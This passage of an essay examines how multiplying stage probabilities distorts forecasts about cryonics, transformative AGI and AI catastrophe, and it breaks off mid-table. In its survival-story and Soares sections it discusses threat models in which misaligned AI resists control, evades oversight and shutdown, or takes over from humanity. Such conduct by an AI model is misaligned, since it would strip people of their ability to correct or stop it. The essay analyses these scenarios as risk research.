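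The same check works for AI. Suppose an estimator lists ten requirements for success, gives each 60%, and multiplies to get 0.6%. The estimator then lists six requirements for AI to end badly, gives each 60%, and gets 4.7%. If "ending badly" means only that success doesn't happen, the two figures must add up to 100%, but they add up to about 5%. At least one list includes optional items as requirements or has the wrong probabilities.

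### Cautious numbers and extreme answers

Suppose the correct probability of some claim is 0.9, and a skeptic splits it into 24 smaller claims that must all be true. A reader who gives each of them 0.95 and treats them as independent ends up with 0.95²⁴, or 0.29. To get 0.9, the reader would have to give each claim about 0.996, which few people would feel comfortable doing even once.

This kind of splitting would have wrongly implied that image generators were impossible. One could easily list two dozen things such a program has to learn, such as what hands look like, what birds look like and which colors go together. Yet image generators exist, largely because the training that teaches a program to draw hands also helps it draw birds. But early image generators were terrible, and developers could improve them over many attempts because an ugly picture harms nobody. Anyone who thinks the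 first serious failure of a very powerful AI would be fatal can accept that the skills are linked and still deny that people will get that many attempts.

Warnings about overconfidence can make the problem worse, because moderate probabilities for each stage can multiply to an extreme one for the outcome. In Silver's case, the market price implied about a 90% chance that Trump would collect enough delegates and an 80% chance that he would then win the convention. Yudkowsky remarks how overconfident those figures would have sounded without the market. But a person who refuses to go above 80% on any of ten stages can't give the outcome more than 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, however good the evidence is.

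Middling numbers make the answer too low when the true probabilities are high, but they can also make it too high. If five independent conditions each have a 10% chance, their joint probability is 0.001%. Someone who is reluctant to go that low and assigns 30% to each gets 0.24%, which is far too high. A pessimist who thinks each requirement for success is very unlikely can therefore fairly reply that a preference for middling numbers makes other people too hopeful. The fault Yudkowsky describes is most serious in long lists of conditions that will each probably hold.

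Fallback probabilities have the same weakness. Most people are reluctant to write 1%, so they write 10% or 20%, which raises the estimate of success. This rarely cancels the effect of putting the conditions too low. Suppose five independent conditions each have a true probability of 0.9 and a true fallback ratio of 0.02, and success is certain if all five hold. The chance of success is then 60%, but an estimator who writes 0.7 and 0.2 gets 25%. If the true figures are instead 0.3 and 0.01, the chance of success is 0.3%, but an estimator who writes 0.4 and 0.2 gets 3.8%. Avoiding extreme probabilities makes the first estimate too low and the second too high.

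### Whether multiplying is a fallacy at all

The chain rule is a theorem, so multiplying correct conditional probabilities can't give a wrong joint probability. Some critics of Yudkowsky's label "multiple-stage fallacy" therefore say that it makes it easy to dismiss any argument with several stages without finding the mistake in it. They say the real errors are treating optional stages as required and failing to condition properly on earlier stages, which usually makes the later probabilities too low. Anyone who alleges either error has to show that it occurs in the particular list being criticized.

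The dispute started with a list about cryonics, the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. In *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities* (Kaufman, 2011), Jeff Kaufman was deciding whether to pay about $300 a year for it. People he asked had guessed that its chance of working was anything from one in two to less than one in a million, without giving reasons. He listed the things that could go wrong and estimated the probability of each. Yudkowsky calls this an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy.

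Kaufman, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, agrees that people can mislead themselves this way but denies that he did. His cryonics estimates were already conditional on nothing having gone wrong earlier, though he hadn't made this clear enough. He deliberately left out alternative routes because he thought one route was far more likely than all the others suggested. He also resented the suggestion that he wanted a low answer, since he would love cryonics to work. Two friends had nearly convinced him that it would, and he became skeptical only after doing the estimate. He wanted to see more examples of the approach, and whether it had been useful, before anyone called it a fallacy.

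Kaufman's answer about alternative routes is the right kind of defense, since an omitted route matters only as much as its probability. His answer about conditioning is less reassuring. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post, who was partly defending him, noted that Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that everything through long-term storage would go well. If it did go well, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry, and people in that world would also be more likely to develop revival technology. The commenter doubted that Kaufman had managed the difficult task of adjusting about 30 probabilities for every such explanation.

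The length of a list doesn't determine the final estimate, however. Kaufman later collected estimates from other people who had worked through the potential problems, and their odds of success ranged from 1:4 to 1:435. He also made a new model that left out the steps he thought very likely to succeed, and he lowered the probability that something unlisted would go wrong because discussion had convinced him that the list was nearly complete.

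In the same comments, someone who made predictions for the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalls breaking a forecast into stages as something the top forecasters "would use all the time." This is one person's memory rather than a comparison of forecasts made with and without stages, but it is some evidence against Yudkowsky's advice never to reason this way.

People who judge the chance of a compound event without multiplying also make mistakes. In *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events* (1973), the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel let participants choose which of two events to bet on. One was drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. The other was drawing red seven times in a row, putting the marble back each time, from a bag that was 90% red. Most preferred the seven draws, although their chance is 0.9⁷, or 48%, against 50% for the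 single draw. Participants also preferred the single draw to getting at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, which has a 52% chance.

The differences between these bets are tiny, so the choices show the direction of the error better than its size. People seem to stay too close to the probability of a single draw. Someone makes this mistake if they think things will probably be fine when ten independent requirements each have a 90% chance of being met, since all ten hold only 35% of the time. The same person would underestimate the danger from ten separate risks of 10% each. Multiplying the probabilities corrects this error, and if the estimates for individual stages are bad, the remedy is to improve them rather than go back to an overall impression.

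### Ten steps to transformative AGI

A long list with careful numbers is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in an essay contest run by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. By transformative AGI it means AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, which is a much higher standard than AGI that is merely very capable. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI with a good record in forecasting competitions. They estimated ten steps, each conditional on the earlier ones:

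| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| People invent a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| The cost of running AGI falls below $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| People invent cheap, good robots and build them at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Human regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
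| Delay caused by AI doesn't derail it | 90% |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. The contest's judges had put the probability between about 10% and 45%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but they defend theirs against two of Yudkowsky's charges. They say that their steps are generic enough to cover the plausible routes, and that they did use conditional probabilities, which raised some of the numbers and lowered others. In a world on its way to transformative AGI, for example, they expect people to build chip factories much faster than they otherwise would, but also expect a higher risk of war and regulation.

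In the comments on the essay, one critic said he couldn't tell what some of the numbers were probabilities *of*. He asked whether the 60% for algorithms meant there was a 40% chance that no algorithm of 2043 could produce AGI even with unlimited computing power. The authors answered that they meant algorithms able to learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computing. That makes the step clearer, but it also brings in the cost of computing, which a later step is supposed to estimate.

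The same critic objected that the steps trade off against one another. Better algorithms need less computing power, and a more capable AI can manage with cruder robots. He compared the calculation to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by working out the chance that all five are above average. If the quantities are independent and symmetric, this method gives 1 in 32. The correct answer is 1 in 2, because a high value for one quantity can make up for a low value for another.

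Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they multiply conditional probabilities, so the comparison doesn't apply. The critic correctly answered that conditioning doesn't help here, because even when the first quantity is known to be above average, the second doesn't have to be. Conditional probabilities give the correct chance that all the steps happen, but they can't show that all the steps are necessary. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did answer him on robots, arguing that existing robot bodies are too poor for most human jobs even with a human-level mind in control. As evidence, they pointed out that companies rarely use remotely operated robots, though plenty of people would control one for a dollar an hour.

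The critic also asked whether a war over Taiwan would make AGI impossible. The authors said that of course it wouldn't. Their 70% was the chance that no war would delay transformative AGI beyond 2043, and they expected that most wars wouldn't. Defined this way, the step is strictly necessary, since a delay beyond 2043 means failure by 2043, but the 70% then depends on how much time is left after the technical steps. The critic saw the figure as a correction for one consideration that slows progress, and thought it would make equal sense to list considerations that speed it up. A product of probabilities can't include those, because no factor can be greater than one, so an estimator who treats considerations as steps can only lower the answer.

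The two sides eventually agreed that much of their disagreement was about how fast AI would speed up its own development. Faster self-improvement would make most of the technical steps easier at the same time.

AI has advanced a great deal since 2023, and by late 2026 AI systems often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This progress bears on the forecast's software steps, so the 60% and 40% from 2023 are now useful as history rather than as current estimates. It doesn't settle the whole forecast, which is about nearly all human work, including physical work, by 2043.

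### The same method in favor of optimism

Optimists can make the same mistakes by listing the steps to disaster. The philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog did something close to this in *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a review of a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The book argues that building superintelligent AI with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Bulldog lists five things that could prevent this, with the probability of each if the earlier ones have failed:

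| What prevents disaster | Probability that it does | Probability that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training methods turn out to align them | 70% | 30% |
| More sophisticated methods align them | 70% | 30% |
| People see a near miss and shut the AI down | 60% | 40% |
| The AI isn't able to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 80% |

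Disaster requires all five to fail, so its probability is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. Bulldog thinks that running such a risk is insane and that the world should do much more about it.

Bulldog knows about the multiple-stage fallacy and denies committing it, because he estimates each probability on the assumption that the earlier protections have failed. He thinks that if Trump got through three of Silver's stages, he would very likely get through the rest, whereas the failure of the first alignment methods doesn't make the failure of later ones close to certain.

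Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that saying "this is conditional" doesn't make it so. Harms accuses Bulldog of all three faults. His main evidence is a passage in which Bulldog justifies his low total by taking "the outside view on each step", meaning roughly that he judges each step by general uncertainty rather than its details. Harms shows that the same modest attitude can lead to a pessimistic answer if the stages are chosen differently. If humanity has to survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, and 99% seems reasonable for each year, the chance of disaster is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

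Bulldog's two 70% figures for alignment deserve the most attention. If ordinary methods fail, that is evidence that alignment is hard and should lower the chance that better methods work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 75% chance that alignment is easy and a 25% chance that it is hard. Each kind of method has a 90% chance of working if alignment is easy and a 10% chance if it is hard. Each then has a 70% chance overall, matching Bulldog's figures, but if ordinary methods fail, the chance that better ones work is only 30%. Replacing the second 70% with 30% raises the probability of disaster from 2.6% to 6.0%.

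Bulldog could answer, without contradiction, that his second 70% is already the conditional figure and that his plain estimate would be higher. A commenter on his review objected instead to his remark that even a 90% chance of things going wrong at each of five stages gives only 59% overall. The commenter expected the errors in those 90% figures to be correlated. Someone who has underestimated the danger at one stage for a general reason, such as too much faith in present methods, has probably underestimated it at the other stages for the same reason.

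Harms also says that the list leaves out some ways things could end badly, such as people misusing an obedient AI or humans slowly losing their influence. Bulldog does estimate misuse separately, at about 8%, so his 2.6% is only part of his estimate of the total chance of catastrophe from AI.

Harms also multiplies probabilities for the shutdown stage. An AI has to do something frightening, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and keep the technology banned more or less permanently. Multiplying 80% for each of these five conditions gives about a third, so he finds Bulldog's 60% much too high. His list is a good reminder of how much the stage requires. But the conditions are linked, since a world that unites and wins is likely to impose a ban as well. His estimate of a third is therefore too low, for the same reason that Silver's 2% was.

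Harms suggests replacing the five stages with two: people might not build superintelligence, perhaps because a near miss frightens them, and if they do build it, things might be fine anyway. In this form, Bulldog's numbers become about a 15% chance that people never build it or stop in time, and about a 97% chance that things go well if they go ahead. These two figures give the same 2.6% as the original five, but Bulldog or anyone else can judge the 97% directly. Someone who accepted all five original numbers but finds 97% too confident has to revise either those numbers or that judgment.

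### Asking for the numbers

People can give different probabilities for the same event depending on how a question is worded. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked people to estimate the chance that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause. The average answer was 58%. When they asked separately about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the average answers added up to 73%. Naming the parts of an event, which psychologists call *unpacking*, tends to make it seem more likely.

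An author who describes seven ways for a condition to fail and none for it to hold will tend to assign it a low probability. If the author also never describes how success might happen without the condition, the estimated probability of success without it will probably be low too. Authors should describe the favorable and unfavorable possibilities in about the same detail. For the condition "governments enforce safety rules", this means describing how enforcement could fail, how it could work, and how things might go well or badly without it.

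It helps to ask about each condition in a fixed order:

1. What would an observer check, and when, to decide whether this condition held?
2. If it failed, what is the most likely reason, and what else would probably be different?
3. Out of 100 futures in which it failed, in how many would success happen anyway?
4. Out of 100 futures in which it held, in how many would success happen?
5. Suppose all the earlier conditions held. What is the most likely explanation, and how likely is this condition in that case?
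6. How likely would it be if the earlier conditions had failed?

The first question identifies items like "algorithms for AGI", where two careful people may be estimating different things. Asking for the fallback probability before p makes it harder to slip from "this probably won't happen" to "we are lost without it". Giving the same answer to the last two questions implies that the condition is independent of the earlier ones, and the estimator should ask what justifies that. For a long list, the two questions about success should assume that all the other conditions hold, as the noisy-AND requires.

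Estimators can write 97% or 2% where they have the evidence. Odds can make the extremes easier to judge, since the step from 98% to 99% looks trivial but halves the chance of failure. For conditions that seem nearly certain, it is often simpler to estimate a whole group at once. Suppose somebody gives eight such conditions 90% each, for a product of 43%, but also gives an 80% chance that all eight will hold. Then either the eight are strongly linked or the separate figures are too low. To reach 80%, the conditions would need to average about 97% each, given that the earlier ones hold.

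The fallback probability should reflect uncertainty about whether a condition is strictly necessary. Suppose an estimator is 80% sure that success is impossible without some condition, and thinks that if it is possible, it would happen 30% of the time. The fallback probability is then 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. Writing zero because the condition is "probably necessary" leaves out that 6%, while writing 30% ignores the argument for necessity.

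## Adding the routes to success that the list leaves out

Success may come by a route the list leaves out. The earlier test for necessity checks whether each item appears in every known route, so it won't reveal a route the estimator has never thought of, such as an enforced ban on very powerful AI.

A ban could make up for the failure of any item on the list, so leaving it out makes several fallback probabilities too low at once. Such a route is best added once, as a separate term. Suppose five independent conditions each have a 50% chance of holding, success is certain if they all hold, and there is a 10% chance that a ban brings success if any of them fails. The chance of success is 0.031 + 0.969 × 0.1, or 12.8%. Giving each condition a fallback ratio of 0.1 and multiplying yields only 0.55⁵, or 5.0%, because that method lowers the chance of success again with every further failure, even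 though a ban works just as well when four conditions fail as when one does.

### Four survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne begin with the routes to success. They consider an argument with two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that such systems will destroy humanity. A survival story is a way for one of these premises to be false over the next few thousand years. They describe four such stories, which are the four layers of safety mentioned earlier.

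In *technical plateau*, the science is too hard for anyone ever to build an AI that could destroy humanity. One reason to doubt this is that AI systems can help to improve AI systems. Threatening humanity also may not require superintelligence, since millions of human-level systems running much of the economy and many weapons might be enough. The shortage of training data or new designs that some skeptics expect to stall progress seems more relevant to the next few decades than to the next few thousand years.

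In *cultural plateau*, humanity bans research on advanced AI. People would have to agree that AI is extremely dangerous, give up its benefits, and trust their rivals to do the same. A frightening accident might lead to a ban, as the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships. But none of the historical examples has held a technology back for a thousand years. This route also conflicts with some safety work, because preventing a frightening accident may prevent the ban that would have followed.

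In this scheme, *alignment* means only that powerful AI systems have goals that give them no reason to destroy humanity. They don't have to be moral saints, and might care only about obscure mathematics. But they would still compete with people for resources and resist human control. If they left Earth, companies would build new systems to exploit.

In *oversight*, dangerous systems exist, but people reliably detect and disable them. However, human inspectors and shutdown switches sometimes fail, and small risks add up over a long period.

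### From the stories to a probability

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. Writing T for technical plateau, B for a ban, A for alignment and O for oversight, the chain rule gives

P(doom) = P(not T) × P(not B | not T) × P(not A | not T, not B) × P(not O | not T, not B, not A)

Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four weighted coins. Humanity survives as soon as one lands heads, and is destroyed if all four land tails. They work out the result for several imaginary people, who give each story the following chance of success if the earlier ones have failed:

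| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.88% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.61% |

The figures are correct, but the paper's explanation of them has some errors. The caption describes multiplying the stories' chances of success, but the calculation multiplies their chances of failure. The text also gives the strong optimist's chance of survival as 6,561 times higher than the pessimist's, but that is the ratio between their chances of doom. Their chances of survival are 99.99% and 34.39%, a ratio of about 2.9.

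A third slip happens to show the effect of leaving out a story. The stated chance of doom is between 24% and 81% for someone who gives each of the four stories between a 5% and a 25% chance. The lower figure should be 0.75⁴, or 32%. Adding a fifth story with a 25% chance would lower it to 24%.

Multiplying only these four failures assumes that the stories are exhaustive, meaning that humanity has no other way to survive. "At least one of the four stories comes true" is then a strictly necessary condition. To relax the assumption, write D for the product of the four failure probabilities, and e for the chance that humanity survives anyway when all four stories have failed. Then

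P(doom) = D × (1 − e)

Here e is the fallback probability of the whole list. If e is 20%, the pessimist's chance of survival rises from 34% to 48%, and the moderate optimist's from 93.75% to 95%. The missing routes add more to the pessimist's estimate because the pessimist thinks the listed routes are more likely to all fail.

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the chance of doom is significant, "say at least 5%". They argue that even someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance must give alignment or oversight at least a 75% chance to keep doom below 5%. This is correct if e is zero. The moderate optimist's 6.25% chance of doom stays at 5% or more only if e is at most 20%.

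### Many AI systems, none able to win

In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, Leonard Dung objects that the four stories may not be exhaustive. He imagines a world with many superhuman AI systems. They keep getting more powerful, so neither plateau has happened. Many or all of them have goals that conflict with human ones, so alignment has failed. Some are entirely beyond human control, so people can't reliably disable them. Yet humanity survives because any system that tried to take over would face others of similar strength. Dung compares this to why no human has yet destroyed humanity. No individual has the power to do it, and people who might want to would struggle to organize a large enough group.

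Cappelen and colleagues had already considered a stable conflict among misaligned systems and rescue by God or aliens, and classed each as a "limit case of oversight". They counted humans merging with AI as a special case of alignment. Broadening the categories this way can guarantee that they cover every future in which humanity survives. Dung replies that it doesn't help with the estimate. If someone arrives at 30% for oversight by thinking about lie detectors and shutdown switches, that figure leaves out the stable conflict, whichever category the conflict belongs to.

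Readers can also overlook cases when a list of disasters is exhaustive by definition. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts events in which AI leads to the killing of all or almost all humans into five categories: those nobody intended, and those intended by a state, another institution, an individual or an AI. Every such event fits at least one category, so Critch and Tsimerman call preventing all five logically necessary for human survival. But their only example of an unintended disaster is a story in which robots gain legal rights, come to dominate the economy and politics, and cover farmland with solar panels until most people starve. Someone who judged the whole category by that story would overlook every other unintended disaster it includes.

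Dung concludes that the survival-story method gives an upper bound on the probability of doom, because adding an overlooked story can only lower the estimate. Adding the stalemate may not lower it by much over thousands of years, because the stalemate would have to last that long, and one system might eventually pull ahead of the others or several might form an alliance. Omitting the stalemate matters more if success means surviving until 2100.

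### The reply and the party

In *AI Survival Stories: Responses to Critics*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that their method in principle gives an upper bound, and are happy to add worlds with many superhuman AI systems as a fifth story. They offer a simple model in which such worlds are safer. Suppose a superintelligent AI has a 50% chance of being aligned. If a single AI dominates, humanity survives half the time. If there are many, about half of them are aligned, and if the two halves bargain peacefully, humanity survives with about half of the world's resources. But the systems may fight, the misaligned ones may find it easy to destroy humanity despite the others, or the aligned ones may be weaker because alignment makes them somewhat less capable.

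This answers only part of Dung's objection. In their model, and in the research they cite on using trusted AI to supervise stronger AI, aligned systems restrain misaligned ones. Dung's example also covers a world with no aligned systems, where humanity's safety depends entirely on a balance of power among systems that don't care about it.

They still doubt that the omission makes their figures much too high, and compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party. You list the obvious reasons the friend might stay away, such as illness, a better party or a canceled babysitter, and estimate the chance of each. Strictly speaking, your answer is an upper bound on the chance that the friend comes, since you could have missed a reason. But it would be odd if the friend stayed away for a reason that wasn't on your list.

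People know why their friends miss parties because they have seen it happen many times. Nobody has seen a species survive the arrival of superintelligent machines, so we have much less reason to trust a list of the ways a species could survive it.

Unlisted routes to survival also distort the upper bound on doom much more when survival is likely. In the analogy, staying away from the party corresponds to survival and coming corresponds to doom. Suppose one absence in twenty has a reason that isn't on the list. If the listed reasons keep the friend away 10% of the time, the upper bound on attendance is 90%, close to the correct figure of 89.5%. If they keep the friend away 93.75% of the time, matching the moderate optimist's chance of survival, the total chance of absence is 93.75/0.95, or 98.7%. The correct chance of attendance is then 1.3%, so the upper bound of 6.25% is almost five times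 too high.

So the four stories could cover nearly all the ways humanity survives, and an estimate based on them could still greatly exaggerate a small chance of doom. That isn't very likely in this example, since e would have to be about 79%. But we can't work out e from a claim that the list covers most routes to survival. The estimator has to ask how often humanity would survive *after every listed route had failed*. In the party example, that means asking how often the friend stays away when healthy, with a babysitter and no better invitation.

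### Whether "something else" can have a number

One way to deal with missing stories is to add a catch-all, a single term covering every route to survival that isn't on the list. Cappelen and colleagues suggest this in the original paper but leave the details to the reader. Dung thinks it can't work, because nobody can judge the probability of a group of scenarios without some concrete idea of what is in it.

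Grossi shows how much the result can change. When he allows for overlap between the stories, the moderate optimist's 6.25% rises to 9.375% or 10.4%. He describes the first change as an increase of roughly 33%, but it is an increase of 50%. The 3.125-point difference is half of the original figure and a third of the new one.

Adding a catch-all for unknown stories instead lowers the probability of doom. If those stories together have a 50% chance of saving humanity after the four known ones fail, the probability falls from 6.25% to 3.125%. If the catch-all contains four separate stories, each with a 50% chance, the probability falls to 0.5⁸, or 0.39%. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for giving the catch-all a number or even a range, and that any probability of doom therefore depends on an arbitrary assumption about it.

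He supports this with the history of technology. Engineers developed the steam engine mainly to pump water out of mines, and Bell Laboratories at first declined to patent the laser because it saw no use for lasers in telephones. He adds that unknown stories may affect one another and the known ones in unknown ways. Even the known stories can affect one another. For example, if people try to ban AI and fail, an AI built later might learn of the attempt and conclude that humans are a threat to it.

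These are good reasons to distrust a precise figure for the catch-all. But leaving it out sets it to zero, which is harder to defend than most alternatives. The fall to 0.39% comes from treating each hidden story as another toss of a fair coin, but dividing one story into four shouldn't make humanity safer. The 0.39% figure also implies that e is about 94%, meaning that humanity would almost always survive after all its known protections had failed. Few people would accept that if they considered it directly.

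The estimator also knows something about the futures that e describes. They contain extremely powerful AI systems whose goals conflict with human survival and which people can't reliably stop. Success there probably requires a stalemate, luck or something nobody has thought of. One person might reasonably put the chance of success at 2%, and another at 40%. For the moderate optimist, the chance of doom is then between 3.75% and 6.1%. The estimates of the imaginary people in the table vary more widely, from 0.01% to 66%, because those people disagree about the four *known* stories. A vague catch-all may therefore add less uncertainty than the items on the list.

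Combining Grossi's two corrections, with his 10.4% and an e of 50%, gives a 5.2% chance of doom, a little below the 6.25% he started with. An estimator who corrects for only overlap or only missing stories can end up further from the truth than one who ignores both.

### Missing routes to disaster

Most arguments about AI risk start from the assumption that humanity will survive and then identify what could destroy it. As Kate Vredenburgh observes in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, the survival-story method instead starts from the assumption that powerful AI will destroy humanity. It therefore counts every future nobody thought of as doom, whereas an argument that lists premises for disaster treats those futures as survival.

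In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith gives his six premises for disaster conditional probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. He points out that such estimates are lower bounds, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if some of the premises were false. For example, one premise is that there will be strong incentives to build AI systems that plan and understand how power works. Someone might build a dangerous one out of scientific curiosity even without strong incentives, or a less sophisticated system that doesn't fit his definition might seek power.

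Carlsmith deals with the omission by adding a catch-all of "a percentage point or two", which he calls especially unprincipled. This brings the total to about 6% or 7%, which still excludes misuse by people. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

In an appendix, Carlsmith also restates the premises in positive form. He gives a 35% chance that it won't be feasible to build such systems by 2070, a 20% chance that the incentives will be weak if it is feasible, and so on. These look much like survival stories, and he combines them the same way, by multiplying the chances that they fail. But his product is a lower bound on the chance of catastrophe, while the product for the four survival stories is an upper bound. This is because weak incentives prevent only the catastrophe he describes, whereas each survival story is supposed to guarantee survival.

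Whether it really does depends on what counts as success. In their reply to Vredenburgh, Cappelen and colleagues mention that the United States and China might fight a nuclear war over the race to build AI, without ever building a powerful one. If success means avoiding every catastrophe to which AI contributes, humanity could then fail even though a technical plateau has happened. Writing g for the chance of disaster when at least one of the four stories comes true, the full formula is

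P(doom) = D × (1 − e) + (1 − D) × g

With D at 6.25%, e at 30% and g at 2%, the two omissions cancel and the answer is again 6.25%. If g is 5% instead, the answer is 9.1%, so the supposed upper bound of 6.25% is too low.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, state the rule for missing routes to disaster exactly. They consider three permanent outcomes: human extinction, a collapse of civilization that can't be reversed, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. Humanity could reach one of these through a sudden catastrophe, but it could also lose its influence gradually as people hand over more decisions to AI. Their formula therefore has two terms:

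P(permanent loss) = P(catastrophe) × P(permanent loss | catastrophe) + P(permanent loss without a catastrophe)

They point out that omitting the second term requires assuming that its probability is zero. They give no numerical estimates, so the numbers here are invented. If a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and a 30% chance of causing permanent loss if it happens, the first term is 3%. If gradual loss has a 4% chance, the total is 7%, more than twice the figure for catastrophes alone. Estimators should leave out the second term only if they explicitly set it to zero and can defend that choice. The same rule applies to a requirement list, where the missing term is success by other routes.

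### Estimating from both ends

Dung recommends combining the two approaches. Survival stories give an upper bound on the chance of disaster and disaster stories give a lower bound, so together they give a range even if both lists are incomplete. If the lower bound comes out above the upper one, at least one of the estimates is wrong. The procedure has six steps:

1. Use the same definition of success and the same time horizon for both lists. Carlsmith's estimate runs to 2070 and the survival stories cover thousands of years, so their published figures can't simply be put together. The two also define catastrophe differently.
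2. List the routes to success, and multiply the chances that each fails if the earlier ones have failed. A requirement list counts as one route, which fails if any strictly necessary item fails. The product is the upper bound on disaster, provided that each route guarantees success.
3. List the ways disaster could happen and add their probabilities, counting each future only once. The sum is the lower bound.
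4. Compare the two. If they conflict, look for the faulty number before doing anything else.
5. Estimate how the futures that neither list covers would turn out. This is the "other" term, and it can be a range.
6. Report the final range, along with the two bounds and the assumption about the "other" term.

Suppose we want to avoid AI systems permanently taking control from humanity by 2100. An estimator thinks there is a 10% chance that nobody will be able to build a system capable of this. If somebody can, the estimator gives an effective ban a 20% chance of preventing it. If no ban prevents it, alignment has a 50% chance of averting a takeover, and if alignment fails too, oversight has a 30% chance. The probability of a takeover is then at most 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7, or about 25%.

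The estimator can also add up the ways to fail. They see an 8% chance that one misaligned system seizes power quickly, and a further 5% chance that, without that happening, many misaligned systems gradually take over human institutions. The chance of failure is therefore at least 13%.

The remaining 12% of futures are on neither list, because all four routes to success have failed but neither disaster has happened. The estimator tries to describe some of these futures, such as a lasting stalemate among misaligned systems, and decides that between a quarter and three quarters of the 12% would turn out well. The chance of disaster is then between 16% and 22%, and e is between 12% and 36%.

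The two bounds are only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate them. If the estimator has been too hopeful about alignment, the true chance of disaster could be above 25%, and if the two disaster stories are less likely than they seemed, it could be below 13%. Someone who thinks of another route to success should add it to the first list with its own probability and lower e, since that route is no longer part of "something else".

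## Checking a published list: Soares's requirements for surviving AGI

Soares thinks survival is a narrow target. He posted his list in July 2022, under the name So8res, because people kept assuming the reverse and asking how he could be so confident that humanity would hit a narrow target of catastrophe. The post contains three headings, an estimate that ruin is more than 90% likely, and fifteen more specific things that need to go right, so it is detailed enough to check item by item.

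### The list in outline

For the state of the world, the list includes:

- There is a way of deploying AGI that would prevent the world's destruction, and it works with systems no more capable than people could realistically align at first.
- At least one leading organization knows such a strategy and accepts it.
- At least one leading organization has enough time to work out how to build AGI that people can align, then build it, align it and deploy it.
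- No government flails around in ways that stop a group from saving the world with AGI.

For technical alignment:

- Some people think of themselves as working on alignment, and their work is a central input into how developers build and deploy AGI.
- They perceive "every single lethal problem" early enough to solve it.
- They work on the problems productively.
- Researchers can build on one another's work, or the problems don't need many steps in sequence, or the teams have a lot of time.
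- Researchers do much of the work without an AGI to study, or the world avoids deploying misaligned AGI until they finish.

For the internal dynamics of the organizations:

- The teams that get AGI first care about alignment in the right ways.
- The bureaucracy can tell real alignment solutions from fake ones.
- People inside the organization detect dangerous warning signs.
- The team doesn't split up in a way that spreads AGI technology to other organizations.
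- The team doesn't leak the technology during development.
- The team doesn't leak insights before then, insofar as secrecy gives it a longer lead.

Three of these items have a further requirement. Having enough time "very likely" means one organization is years ahead of all the others, or every organization able to build AGI is cautious and avoids pressuring the others. The ability to recognize fake solutions very likely has to work under immense social and time pressure. The people who notice warning signs "might need" a great deal of social capital, meaning enough standing with their colleagues to be taken seriously.

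Soares uses "very likely" and "might" for conditions that raise the probability of success but aren't strictly required. Treating all eighteen as strict requirements, giving each 80% and multiplying would therefore be a mistake, and would yield 1.8%. The specific items also spell out what the three headings involve, so multiplying the probabilities of items and headings together would count the same risks twice.

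### Soares's caveats

Soares calls the list a toy model and says his real views are subtler and take in more factors. The list assumes that people face an alignment problem under some time pressure. They might avoid the problem, for example by learning to run fast, accurate copies of human brains on computers before anyone builds AGI, although he thinks this would bring plenty of risks of its own. The chance of success is at least as high as the chance of avoiding the problem, however many requirements the list contains. Soares is pessimistic about the alternatives he knows of, so he still puts the chance of ruin above 90% after including them.

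He also says some items trade off against each other. A good enough technical solution might make up for bad dynamics inside the team or poor coordination between countries. So he himself gives the third heading, and part of the first, a fallback probability above zero.

Soares doesn't get his 90% by multiplying the items' probabilities. He sees three ways humanity might survive: he could be wrong about its competence, his whole model could be badly wrong for some other reason, or people could meet all the requirements, which he gives only a "teeny chance". The product measures only the last. So showing that it is too low is a fair criticism of the list, but wouldn't necessarily move his overall estimate by the same amount.

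### Sorting the items

Success here means that misaligned AI neither kills nearly everyone nor permanently takes control within our lifetimes. The background assumption, which is Soares's own, is that people face the alignment problem under time pressure. A lasting ban on AGI or an early breakthrough in copying brains would make that assumption false, so neither is a counterexample to any item on the list.

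| Item | Type | Reason |
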